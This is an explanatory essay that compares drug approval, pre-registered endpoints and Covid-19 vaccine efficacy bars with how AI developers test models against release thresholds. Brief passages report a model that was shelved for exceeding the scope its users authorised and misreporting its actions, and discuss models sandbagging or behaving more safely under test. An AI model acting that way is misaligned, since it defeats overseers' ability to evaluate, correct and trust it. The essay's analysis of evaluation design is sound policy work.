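# What drug approval and emergency authorization teach about thresholds for releasing AI models

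## What do drug regulators and AI developers decide before a release?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a new medicine for sale. Since 1962, the law has required a medicine's maker to show that it works, not only that it is acceptably safe. Companies that build the most capable AI models make a comparable decision before they release one. They test the model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with thresholds they have published, and decide whether the public may use it. No US statute requires them to get an agency's approval first.

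Drug regulators have more than sixty years of experience with pass marks of this kind, including how companies get around them, while AI developers have about three. How much of the regulators' experience applies to AI depends on how similar the two decisions are.

### A drug's path to approval

Before a company can give people a new pill meant to prevent heart attacks, for example, it must send the FDA the results of its laboratory and animal tests and a plan for the first human trial. The agency has 30 days to object, and it can halt the trial later if something goes wrong. An ethics board must also approve the trial. In phase 1, the company typically gives the pill to a few dozen healthy volunteers, mostly to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients and looks for early signs that the pill works. Phase 3, the most expensive, often involves thousands of patients.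 Half get the pill and half get a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. The whole process usually takes most of a decade, and roughly nine in ten drugs that start it never reach the market.

The company designs and pays for these trials, usually after discussing the phase 3 design with FDA staff, but the FDA judges the results. The company gives the agency the data on individual patients and pays a fee of more than four million dollars for the review. The agency's own doctors and statisticians redo the analysis, inspect some of the trial sites and sometimes ask a panel of outside experts for advice, which they don't have to follow. If the FDA refuses approval, the company may run another trial or give up, but it may not sell the pill.

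The reviewers look first at the endpoint, the outcome a trial measures. For the pill, it might be whether a patient has a heart attack within three years. Most trials measure many outcomes, so the company names one as the primary endpoint, which determines whether the trial succeeds. The company makes this choice and writes down the analysis and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, which is called pre-specification.

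A trial's result depends partly on chance. Suppose 5,000 patients take the pill and 5,000 take the placebo, and that 400 on the pill have a heart attack against 500 on the placebo. The pill seems to have cut the rate by two percentage points, from 10% to 8%, but a different 10,000 patients would have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians therefore report a range of effects compatible with the data, usually at a 95% confidence level. Here the range is a reduction of 0.9 to 3.1 points. The two ends of the range are called confidence bounds, and for a drug the lower one matters most. The pill passes because its lower bound is above zero.

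If the trial had only 500 patients in each group and the same rates, the estimate would still be a reduction of two points, but the range would run from a reduction of 5.5 points to an increase of 1.5. The pill would fail because the reviewers could not rule out that it does nothing or causes harm.

Under the usual rule, a useless drug passes about one trial in forty by luck, which is called a false positive. It would pass two trials only about once in 1,600 tries, which is one reason the FDA for decades generally wanted two successful trials.

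A trial that counts heart attacks can take three years, and trials in some diseases take much longer. A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measure used in place of the outcome that matters, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival in cancer. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that the agency judges reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug helps patients. A cancer drug might go on sale because it shrank tumours in a third of patients, years before anyone knows whether those patients live longer.

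An emergency use authorization (EUA) temporarily permits the use of a product that the FDA has not approved. The agency can grant one during a declared emergency if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached Americans this way in December 2020.

### An AI model's path to release

A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside a program, first so that it predicts text and then so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. Developers don't program each ability individually, so they have to test the model afterwards to find out what it can do.

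A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could do severe harm or help someone do it. Testers might ask it to troubleshoot laboratory work with a virus, or they might connect it to a practice computer network and see whether it breaks in. Some evaluations measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources alone. For example, one group might plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help while another plans it with only a search engine.

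The developer then compares the results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with ordinary scientific training real help in developing a biological weapon. If the model falls below the threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary protections. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer either withholds it or adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. Developers publish these rules in documents called safety frameworks.

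The AI developer designs the tests, pays for most of them, judges the results and decides whether to release the model. Outside evaluators and government institutes also examine some models, but usually on terms agreed with the developer. AI has no counterpart to the 30 days the FDA gets to review a planned trial before the first volunteer takes a pill. This may matter more than it seems, because testing a model means running it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made this point in an October 2026 interview. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account of the interview by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, he said that a model stored as a file does nothing by itself. The risk starts when the company runs the model to test it, and much then depends on whether the test environment is really sealed.

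OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and whether it reported the actions it had taken, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI shelved the model even though Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it had improved at sustained work on difficult tasks, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report.

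The episode shows a developer rejecting its own model based on its own tests. It does not show a capability threshold in operation, because those two evaluations tested how the model behaves rather than what it can do. It is unclear from the phrase about the bar what the bar was, or whether OpenAI had set it before the results came in. The previous model is a natural basis for comparison, but that basis changes with every release.

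Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit but objected that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Drug approval helps show why this matters. A company that shelves an unapproved drug cannot later sell it without the FDA's agreement. If OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was as unilateral as Jackson believed, the company could have reversed it the next day without any regulator's agreement.

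### Which way a weak test errs

Drug approval and AI release differ in what the company has to show, as well as in who decides. A drug company has to show that its drug has a benefit, while an AI developer has to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards contain that ability. A test too weak to settle the question therefore has different consequences in the two cases.

The small trial of the heart pill was a weak test, and it kept the pill off the market. In a hypothetical uplift study with 20 people in each group, four people with only a search engine complete the dangerous task, and six with the model do. The difference is ten percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from roughly a 17-point drop to a 37-point gain. The developer can truthfully report that it found no statistically significant uplift. A drug company with that result would have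 failed to prove its case, but for the AI developer it looks like good news, even though the data are compatible with a model that nearly triples the success rate.

A weak test therefore makes a drug less likely to be approved but a model more likely to be released. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding by a regulator or a developer. A drug company that skimps on its trial mostly hurts its own chance of approval. An AI developer that recruits too few participants, or spends too little time drawing out the model's best performance, gets a more reassuring result, so it has less incentive to test thoroughly. The same problem applies to safeguards. A team that fails to get past the filters in two days has shown less than a team that fails after two months, yet both can report that nobody got through.

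Developers have reasons to test rigorously. A disaster would harm them badly, and the Astra case is evidence that an unfavourable result can stop a release. By default, an inconclusive result favours release, but a developer can choose to treat it as a failure and apply the stronger safeguards anyway, which would bring its practice much closer to the drug rule.

Unlike a pill, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton raised the possibility that a model might hide its abilities or act more safely under test than in real use. Deliberately performing below one's ability in a test is called sandbagging. If a model behaved in these ways, even a large and careful evaluation could underestimate its abilities or risks.

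Drug companies must also show safety, and there the logic is much the same as for AI. A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 patients would probably miss a liver injury that affects one patient in 10,000, and the drug would appear safe. But the FDA can weigh a known or suspected harm against a demonstrated benefit, which is why it approves cancer drugs that make patients very ill.

It is much less clear what benefits would be weighed against the risks of an AI model. *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), a short paper from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, lists ten points from a discussion among experts. One is the lack of consensus on what counts as efficacy for AI, as distinct from safety. If nobody agrees on how to measure the benefit, a release threshold can only be a limit on harm.

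### Hinton's call for drug-style approval

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" predate 2026. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of a project that began in early 2023, as more people called for regulators to examine AI before it reached the market. Also in 2024, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell published an analysis of the pitfalls of approval regulation for AI.

Hinton argued that AI should face requirements at least as demanding as those for new drugs on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026, a week after OpenAI shelved Astra. According to 凤凰网, he told the host, Nayeema Raza, that nobody can simply make a new drug and put it on the market. He said the maker has to convince the FDA, which takes a lot of work and about a billion dollars.

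Hinton heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators, according to 虎嗅网, and found it persuasive. This was probably the closed meeting at the Capitol on 16 September described in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026), an article on a Greek news site. Hinton came away slightly more optimistic about politicians, though he noted that the senators who chose to attend were the ones already worried about AI.

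He wanted AI companies to gather evidence of safety before releasing a model and to have somebody independent assess it, as under drug-style rules. At present, a company often releases a model, watches what happens and repairs the faults. He was not asking for a halt to AI, which he thought was too useful and too lucrative to stop. He compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. He expected resistance, observing that large AI companies generally say they support reasonable regulation but tend to dislike specific rules.

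The proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer and have an outside body make the judgment. Neither change would by itself fix weak tests. An agency that accepted a finding of "no significant uplift" from a study of 40 people would clear the same models that a developer would. Much therefore depends on what evidence the agency would demand, a question Shibu (2026) raised in *He Helped Create Modern AI* by asking what it would take to get a green light.

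Experts convened by the AI Now Institute considered "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and thought it more productive to ask which of the FDA's powers would suit which stage of building and supplying AI. They also thought the agency's strength came partly from the information it extracts from companies, and that AI urgently needed similar disclosure because so little is visible from outside. On that view, a premarket review could be worth having even if the regulator rarely refused a release, since the developer would have to show its evidence to someone outside the company.

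Time is another difficulty. Hinton guessed that perhaps one or two years remained before matters became much worse, though he said this was speculation. 虎嗅网 read this as an estimate of how long governments have to prepare, not as a forecast of catastrophe. Either way, that is far less time than a single drug usually takes to get from its first human trial to approval.

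## Why fix the test and the pass mark before seeing the results?

The company testing the heart pill named heart attacks within three years as its primary endpoint before it enrolled anyone. If it had waited until it saw the results, it could also have chosen from strokes, deaths, hospital admissions, chest pain and blood pressure, measured at several dates and in patients of different ages. With so many options, it would have had a good chance of finding one on which the pill looked effective, even if the pill did nothing. The same result is weaker evidence when the company could have reported many others in its place.

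### Many endpoints

When statisticians test an endpoint at the 5% level, they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between the groups where none exists. A useless drug therefore has a 95% chance of showing no effect on one endpoint, and about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of showing none across 20 independent endpoints. That leaves about a 64% chance of an apparent effect on at least one.

Half of those flukes would make the drug look harmful, and no company would present them as a success. If we count only the flukes that favor the drug, the chance of error on each endpoint is 2.5%, the same one in forty as before, and the chance of at least one false success among 20 endpoints is about 40%. The FDA's guidance to companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), uses the same method and gives about 22% for ten endpoints. The true figures are usually somewhat lower because real endpoints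 tend to be correlated. For example, patients who have fewer heart attacks also die less often. But testing extra doses, dates and subgroups of patients adds more chances of a false success in the same way.

A company can legitimately test 20 endpoints if it sets a stricter threshold for each one. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each endpoint has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. The heart pill, with its 10,000 patients, would still pass. With 5,000 patients and the same heart attack rates, it would pass at 5% but fail at 0.25%. A company that names a single primary endpoint keeps the 5% threshold and can run a smaller trial.

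Another method is to put the endpoints in a fixed order, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. Either method works only if the company commits to it before seeing the results, because a company that could choose the order afterwards would put the successes first.

### Repeated looks

A company can also get extra chances to pass with a single endpoint. As results come in, the gap between pill and placebo drifts up and down by luck. If the company checks every few months and stops as soon as the gap is big enough, even a useless pill has many opportunities to pass.

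Klim McPherson, a British statistician, explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. He showed that testing the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level raises the overall chance of a false positive to nearly 20% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). The increase is smaller than the 40% that ten independent tests would produce because each test includes all the earlier patients. McPherson proposed a stricter 1.07% level for every test, which brings the overall chance back to 5%.

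Statisticians have since worked out other ways to divide the permitted error. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare three of them for a trial with five looks. Pocock's rule sets the threshold at about 1.6% at every look. Peto's sets it at 0.1% for the first four looks and 5% for the last. The O'Brien-Fleming rule is extremely strict at the start and relaxes to about 4% at the end. Under the Peto and O'Brien-Fleming rules, looking early lowers the final threshold little or not at all, but a company can stop early only if the result is overwhelming.

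One trial is testing whether clearing a common stomach bacterium prevents new tumours after surgery for stomach cancer. Its protocol, *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy* (2025), sets a significance threshold of 0.3% at the halfway point and 4.9% at the end. These add up to slightly more than 5%, which is allowed because the final analysis includes the data already analysed at the halfway point.

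### What binds the company

The main document is the protocol, which sets out who may enter the trial, what treatment they get, and which endpoints the investigators will measure and when. A separate statistical analysis plan covers choices that the protocol may leave open, such as how to count patients who drop out. The statisticians should finish this plan before they learn which patients got the drug.

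Both documents can stay in a company's files, so regulators and journals also wanted a public record. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Investigators enter their primary and secondary endpoints, and the site keeps earlier versions of each entry so readers can see what changed and when. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced they would publish only trials registered in advance. In 2007 Congress made registration mandatory for many trials and required companies to post their results.

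Somebody still has to look at the data during a trial, so that it can be stopped if the drug is killing patients. Large trials usually give this job to an independent data monitoring board, which sees the results for each group while the company and the treating doctors do not. In the protocol for *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs, the board reviews the data when the trial is a quarter, half and three quarters complete. At the first review, the boundary for harm is a gap of 2.37 standard errors (the usual unit of chance variation), while the boundary for benefit is 4.33. The boundary for harm is lower because the investigators wanted to hear about harm long before they had proved it.

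Even the board's decisions can reveal information about the results. *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* (GMP News) describes an FDA suggestion for trials that enlarge their sample after an early look at the data. The company can tell the hospitals that enrolment has not reached its target, but not what the new target is, because they might use that number to work out how the drug was doing.

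The strongest commitment available in the United States is a special protocol assessment, a written agreement between the company and the FDA on a trial's design. Under the procedure described in the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the company submits its protocol before the trial begins, and the agency aims to answer within 45 days. An agreement covers the critical elements, such as who may enter, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analyses. It does not guarantee approval, and a company may run its trial without one.

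An agreement binds the FDA as well as the company. Once the trial has begun, the terms can change only if both sides agree in writing or if the FDA identifies a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. If the company changes the endpoint on its own, the FDA is no longer bound. AI developers, by contrast, write their safety frameworks alone and have sometimes changed them without announcing it.

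### Large heart trials before and after registration

If investigators had been choosing favourable endpoints, requiring them to declare endpoints in advance should have made successes rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary endpoint, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

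None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, and all of the later ones had. Twelve of the later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary endpoint. If nobody had known which endpoint was primary, nearly half of the later trials could therefore have claimed success, which is not far from the earlier rate. In seven of the 30 earlier papers, the investigators did not specify a primary endpoint.

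Registration began for every trial at the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely cause, because about the same share of trials used a placebo before (60%) and after (64%). A shortage of good drugs is also unlikely, since nearly all the trials tested treatments already in use. They took better routine care more seriously, because a drug has less room to help if patients on placebo already do well. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin concluded that their data could not show that registration caused the drop.

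A change in what the trials measured probably also explains part of the drop, though not most of it. Kaplan and Irvin do not discuss this, but many of the earlier trials they list measured surrogates such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can shift more easily than it can prevent deaths. By a rough sort of the listed endpoints (not Kaplan and Irvin's own analysis), 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a surrogate, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks or strokes, the share showing a benefit still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

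Other fields show much smaller differences or none. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* covers 1,070 trials. Of the trials registered in advance, 67% had positive results, against 73% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Among 169 acupuncture trials in *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, 58% of those registered in advance had a significant primary result, against 51% of the others. If registration reduced biased reporting, one would expect the opposite. A weakness of both comparisons is that investigators who choose to register may differ from those who don't.

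The 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary endpoint. Registration may well have contributed to the drop in favourable results among heart trials, but the difference between 57% and 8% is a poor measure of its effect.

### Antidepressant trials as filed and as published

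Comparing two accounts of the same trials avoids most of these problems. Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application. They file the protocol beforehand, so the agency can check the results against the plan. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the same trials in medical journals.

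The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and companies or investigators published all but one of them. The other 36 were negative or questionable. Of these, 22 went unpublished, three appeared as failures, and 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed success. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive.

| How the trial appeared in journals | Positive according to the FDA | Negative or questionable according to the FDA |
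|---|---|---|
| As positive | 37 | 11 |
| As not positive | 0 | 3 |
| Not at all | 1 | 22 |

The 11 trials are examples of outcome switching, which means reporting a different endpoint from the one fixed in advance without disclosing the change. In each, the drug failed on the primary endpoint, and the article presented another, favourable result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the failed result.

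Unpublished failures and switched endpoints together made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap came from companies not submitting failed trials and how much from journals rejecting them.

More than a decade later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), using 30 trials of four newer drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive, and all 15 of those were published as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' efficacy had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard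 deviations.

Two of the remaining eight negative trials show why an analysis plan has to cover details such as how to handle dropouts. Both tested desvenlafaxine. The published article pooled them, used a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. Pooling alone would not have been enough, because the primary results reported by the FDA were still compatible with no effect when pooled.

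The other six were never published, and five of those had tested a single drug, vilazodone. The FDA knew about all five but approved vilazodone based on two positive trials. Pre-specification limits how many chances a company gets within a trial, but not how many trials it may run. A useless drug has about a 1 in 83 chance of passing at least two of seven trials, compared with 1 in 1,600 for passing two out of two. That is still unlikely, and effective antidepressants often fail in individual trials, so the approval may have been sound. But doctors who relied on the journals could not weigh the two successes against the five failures, as the FDA could.

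### When nobody checks the plan

Registration was supposed to protect doctors and other readers the way the FDA's files protect the FDA. But a registry entry does not stop researchers from switching endpoints, so someone has to compare it with the published article. Journals were the obvious candidates to do this.

For six weeks in late 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked the endpoints reported for every trial published in five leading medical journals against the trial's protocol or, where no protocol from before the trial was public, its registry entry. They counted a changed endpoint as correctly reported if the article declared the change. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) still had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary endpoints and 55% of the secondary ones, and on average they added more than five new endpoints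 without declaring them.

The 87% is a harsh measure, since a single missing secondary endpoint counted against a trial. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary endpoint, which is more serious. Goldacre and colleagues did not examine whether the changes made the treatments look better, but they cite a 2015 review of earlier studies, eight of which had examined this and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

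The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison had taken Goldacre's trained team between one and seven hours per trial.

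Goldacre and colleagues accepted any change to a trial's endpoints as long as the investigators disclosed it. They added two endpoints to their own study after it had begun and declared both. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* pointed out that an original plan can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship," but the team's rule already allowed for changes to the plan. The editors also complained that registry entries were often vague or out of date, and they had a point. For one trial, the team found three different sets of endpoints, in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period.

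The 2007 law has not ensured that anyone checks, either. By 2022, according to Turner and colleagues, US authorities had failed to collect more than five billion dollars in fines accrued under it. Registering AI tests in advance would presumably have the same problem unless someone were assigned to compare each report with its plan.

A published trial can mislead readers even when nobody has changed the test or the pass mark. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (2018) followed 105 antidepressant trials and found 15 negative ones that were published with their results still negative. In five of these, the abstract concluded that the treatment worked.

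### When the regulator withdraws its agreement

Drug regulators compare the results with the plan, but new evidence can make the plan outdated. Amarin sells Vascepa, a purified fish-oil capsule that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA had approved it for people with very high triglycerides. Amarin wanted to sell it to a much larger group, people already taking statins whose levels were only moderately high, and the FDA agreed to the design of a trial called ANCHOR under a special protocol assessment. The agreed primary endpoint was the change in triglycerides, and Vascepa met it.

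In October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement. According to BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update*, the agency no longer considered a fall in triglycerides sufficient to show that a drug reduces cardiovascular risk in these patients. Other trials had already weakened that assumption. In two trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list, published in 2010 and 2011, adding other triglyceride-lowering drugs to statins did not significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

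The withdrawal followed an unfavourable vote by the FDA's outside advisers. FDAnews called the withdrawal a surprise move (*FDA Pulls Amarin’s SPA for Vascepa Trial, Casting Further Doubt on sNDA*, 2013), and Amarin's shares fell 16% in after-hours trading (Citeline, *RESCINDED*). The company appealed within the agency and lost, and in 2015 the FDA refused the wider use (Citeline, *FDA rejects expanded use of Amarin's Vascepa*).

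Amarin had some reason to feel cheated, because it had run the trial the FDA agreed to and met the endpoint the FDA accepted. If regulators often withdrew such agreements, companies would have little reason to seek them, and a regulator could use "new science" as a pretext for rejecting a result it disliked. But the FDA's drug centre withdrew fewer than 1% of the more than 1,000 agreements it made between 1997 and 2016. Keeping the one with Amarin would have meant approving a heart drug for a very large number of people based on a measure the agency no longer trusted.

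The FDA also had to give its reason in writing and hear Amarin's objections, so the change of standard was at least visible. The agency objected more to the endpoint than to the drug. Amarin was already running a larger trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and related events. In 2018 the company reported that Vascepa had cut these events by about a quarter, and in 2019 the FDA approved the drug for wider use.

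## How did regulators choose the number a drug must reach?

Amarin and the FDA disagreed about what a trial should measure. A regulator also has to decide how large the effect must be, and for most drugs the FDA publishes no figure. It made an exception for Covid-19 vaccines in June 2020, when it told companies the number shortly before Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began their large trial.

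### An estimate of 50% and a bound of 30%

Vaccine efficacy is the share of cases that a vaccine prevents. If 100 people on placebo fall ill and 40 fall ill in a vaccinated group of the same size, the efficacy is 60%. The FDA asked for an estimated efficacy of at least 50% on the primary endpoint, with a lower confidence bound above 30%. It applied the same test to any early look at the data, according to its *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing paper that reprints the June guidance. These were recommendations, and a company could propose another approach.

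The 30% bound makes it less likely that a vaccine passes by luck. Suppose a trial ends with 60 cases, 20 among the vaccinated and 40 on placebo. The estimated efficacy is 50%, but the range of plausible values extends down to about 12%. If the trial runs until it has 160 cases, split 53 to 107, the estimate is still about 50%, but the lower bound rises to just above 30%.

At about 160 cases, the two requirements are nearly equivalent. The bound is harder to meet than the estimate in a smaller trial and easier in a larger one. If a huge trial showed beyond reasonable doubt that a vaccine prevents 40% of cases, the vaccine would easily clear the 30% bound but fail the requirement for the estimate, because the FDA did not think 40% was enough.

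In October 2020, Doran Fink, a deputy director in the FDA's vaccines office, explained to the agency's outside advisers why it would not accept every vaccine that was clearly better than nothing (Fink 2020, *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*). A weak vaccine in wide use could do more harm than good, because people might feel protected and drop other precautions, and the vaccine could make it harder to test better ones.

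It could also allow even weaker successors, a problem Fink called "bio-creep". Once a proven vaccine exists, giving volunteers a placebo may be unethical, so a company may have to compare its new vaccine with the old one. Under the June guidance, the new vaccine would pass if the data ruled out a case rate more than 10% higher than the old vaccine's. At worst, each new vaccine would allow 10% more cases than the last. An initial efficacy of 50% would then fall to 33% after three such steps and to about 3% after seven.

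Fink added that without a strict test, the risk that a weak vaccine passes by chance grows with the number of vaccines in late-stage trials, just as the risk of a false success grows with the number of endpoints in a trial. If the lower bound on efficacy must exceed 30% instead of zero, a vaccine that needs the same amount of luck to pass would still prevent nearly a third of cases.

### Why 50%?

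A week after the guidance came out, Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, described 50% as the level the agency could tolerate (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No," he said.

Marks reasoned that if the FDA went much below 50%, the lower bounds would fall so low that a vaccine might do very little. If it insisted on 70% or 80%, there might be no vaccine until infection had spread so widely that the population was immune anyway. He also thought that eradicating the virus would probably take a vaccine about 70% effective, given to at least 70% of people. He was therefore willing to accept a vaccine that would not end the pandemic by itself rather than risk waiting for one that came too late.

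So the FDA chose the number by judgment, but it did so in public and before any company had a result to defend. AI developers could set a limit on uplift the same way, without a formula. This is an inference from the vaccine case, since Marks was not talking about AI.

The World Health Organization (WHO) preferred 70% efficacy lasting a year but would accept 50% lasting six months, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sets Bar for COVID-19 Vaccine Approval at 50% Effectiveness*. BioSpace called these targets more stringent than the FDA's. The minimum efficacy was the same, but the WHO also required protection to last.

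Heidt reported in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* that vaccine experts disagreed about whether 50% was too low or too high. Days before the guidance appeared, Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease scientist, had said he would "settle" for 75%, according to Inside Health Policy, a trade newsletter. Data on existing vaccines supported both views. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out that an Ebola vaccine approved in 2019 had an estimated efficacy of 100%, with a lower bound of 63.5%, while that winter's flu vaccine was only 22% to 45% effective.

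The dispute mattered less than it seemed to at the time. Kremsner, Ahuad Guerrero and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy and safety of the CVnCoV SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine candidate*, searched the literature in September 2021 and found eight primary publications, with efficacies from 62% to 95%. A bar of 60% would have excluded none of them, and a bar of 75% would have excluded at least one. Companies with poor results may have been slower to publish, so the full range was possibly wider.

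### Pfizer and BioNTech

Pfizer and BioNTech raised their planned enrolment from 30,000 people to 44,000, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. The strength of a vaccine trial's evidence depends mainly on how many participants fall ill, and a larger trial collects those cases sooner. The companies planned four interim analyses and a final one at 164 cases. Their protocol set a pass mark for each, chosen so that a vaccine with a true efficacy of 30% or less would be very unlikely to pass.

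| Total cases | Most cases allowed among the vaccinated | Estimated efficacy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 76.9% |
| 62 | 15 | 68.1% |
| 92 | 25 | 62.7% |
| 120 | 35 | 58.8% |
| 164 | 53 | 52.3% |

The plan to first analyze the results at 32 cases was controversial. Other vaccine companies planned to wait longer, as Fortune (2020) reported, and 32 cases is very little evidence for judging a product meant for hundreds of millions of healthy people. After discussions with the FDA, Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) dropped the 32-case analysis and agreed to wait for at least 62 cases. An independent monitoring committee made its first analysis on 8 November, when there were 94 cases.

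The companies dropped the look before the committee had analysed the data, and doing so took away a chance to pass. Disclosing the change in the same press release as the result might look suspicious, but there would have been more reason to worry if they had added a look or lowered a pass mark.

The committee found that the vaccine's efficacy was above 90%. With equal-sized groups, that means at most eight of the 94 cases were among the vaccinated. A Pfizer spokesperson told Castaneda, a reporter for Clinical Trials Arena, that the nearest threshold was the 62.7% efficacy set for 92 cases. That threshold would have allowed 25 of the 92 cases to be among the vaccinated.

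The trial continued to its final analysis, which found eight cases among 17,411 vaccinated people (0.046%) and 162 among 17,511 on placebo (0.925%), according to *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*. The rate in the vaccinated group was about 5% of the rate in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. The confidence interval ran from 90.3% to 97.6%, and its lower end was three times the minimum the FDA had asked for.

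### CureVac

CureVac, another German company, had a much closer result. It tested its first Covid-19 vaccine on nearly 40,000 adults in Europe and Latin America. According to PMLive, an interim analysis of 134 cases put the efficacy at 47% and missed the success criteria the company had set in advance, but the trial continued.

At the final analysis, Kremsner and colleagues counted 83 cases among the vaccinated and 145 on placebo. The vaccinated group had been observed for longer in total, so the researchers compared cases per 100 person-years, which were 4.8 among the vaccinated and 9.2 on placebo. This gives an efficacy of 48.2%, compared with 43% from the raw counts. The 95.8% confidence interval ran from 31.0% to 61.4%. It was slightly wider than the usual 95% interval because earlier analyses had used up some of the permitted chance of a false positive.

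The lower bound for CureVac's vaccine was therefore one percentage point above the required 30%, and its efficacy estimate was less than two points below the required 50%. Based on the trial's case counts, three fewer cases among the vaccinated would have raised the estimate to 50.1%, while two additional cases would have lowered the bound to below 30%.

CureVac's trial succeeded by the company's own protocol, which required only that the lower bound on efficacy exceed 30%. Kremsner and colleagues, some of whom worked for CureVac, said it had succeeded but noted that the WHO also recommended an efficacy of at least 50%. The FDA had asked for both, and the vaccine missed the 50% criterion. A company that sets its own criteria can leave out one that its product will miss, even without knowing in advance which one that will be.

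Some other results looked better. Efficacy among people aged 18 to 60 was 52.5%, with a lower bound of 36.2%, which would have met both requirements. Efficacy against moderate or severe disease was 70.7%. But CureVac had planned these analyses as secondary endpoints, so they were weaker evidence than a success on the primary endpoint.

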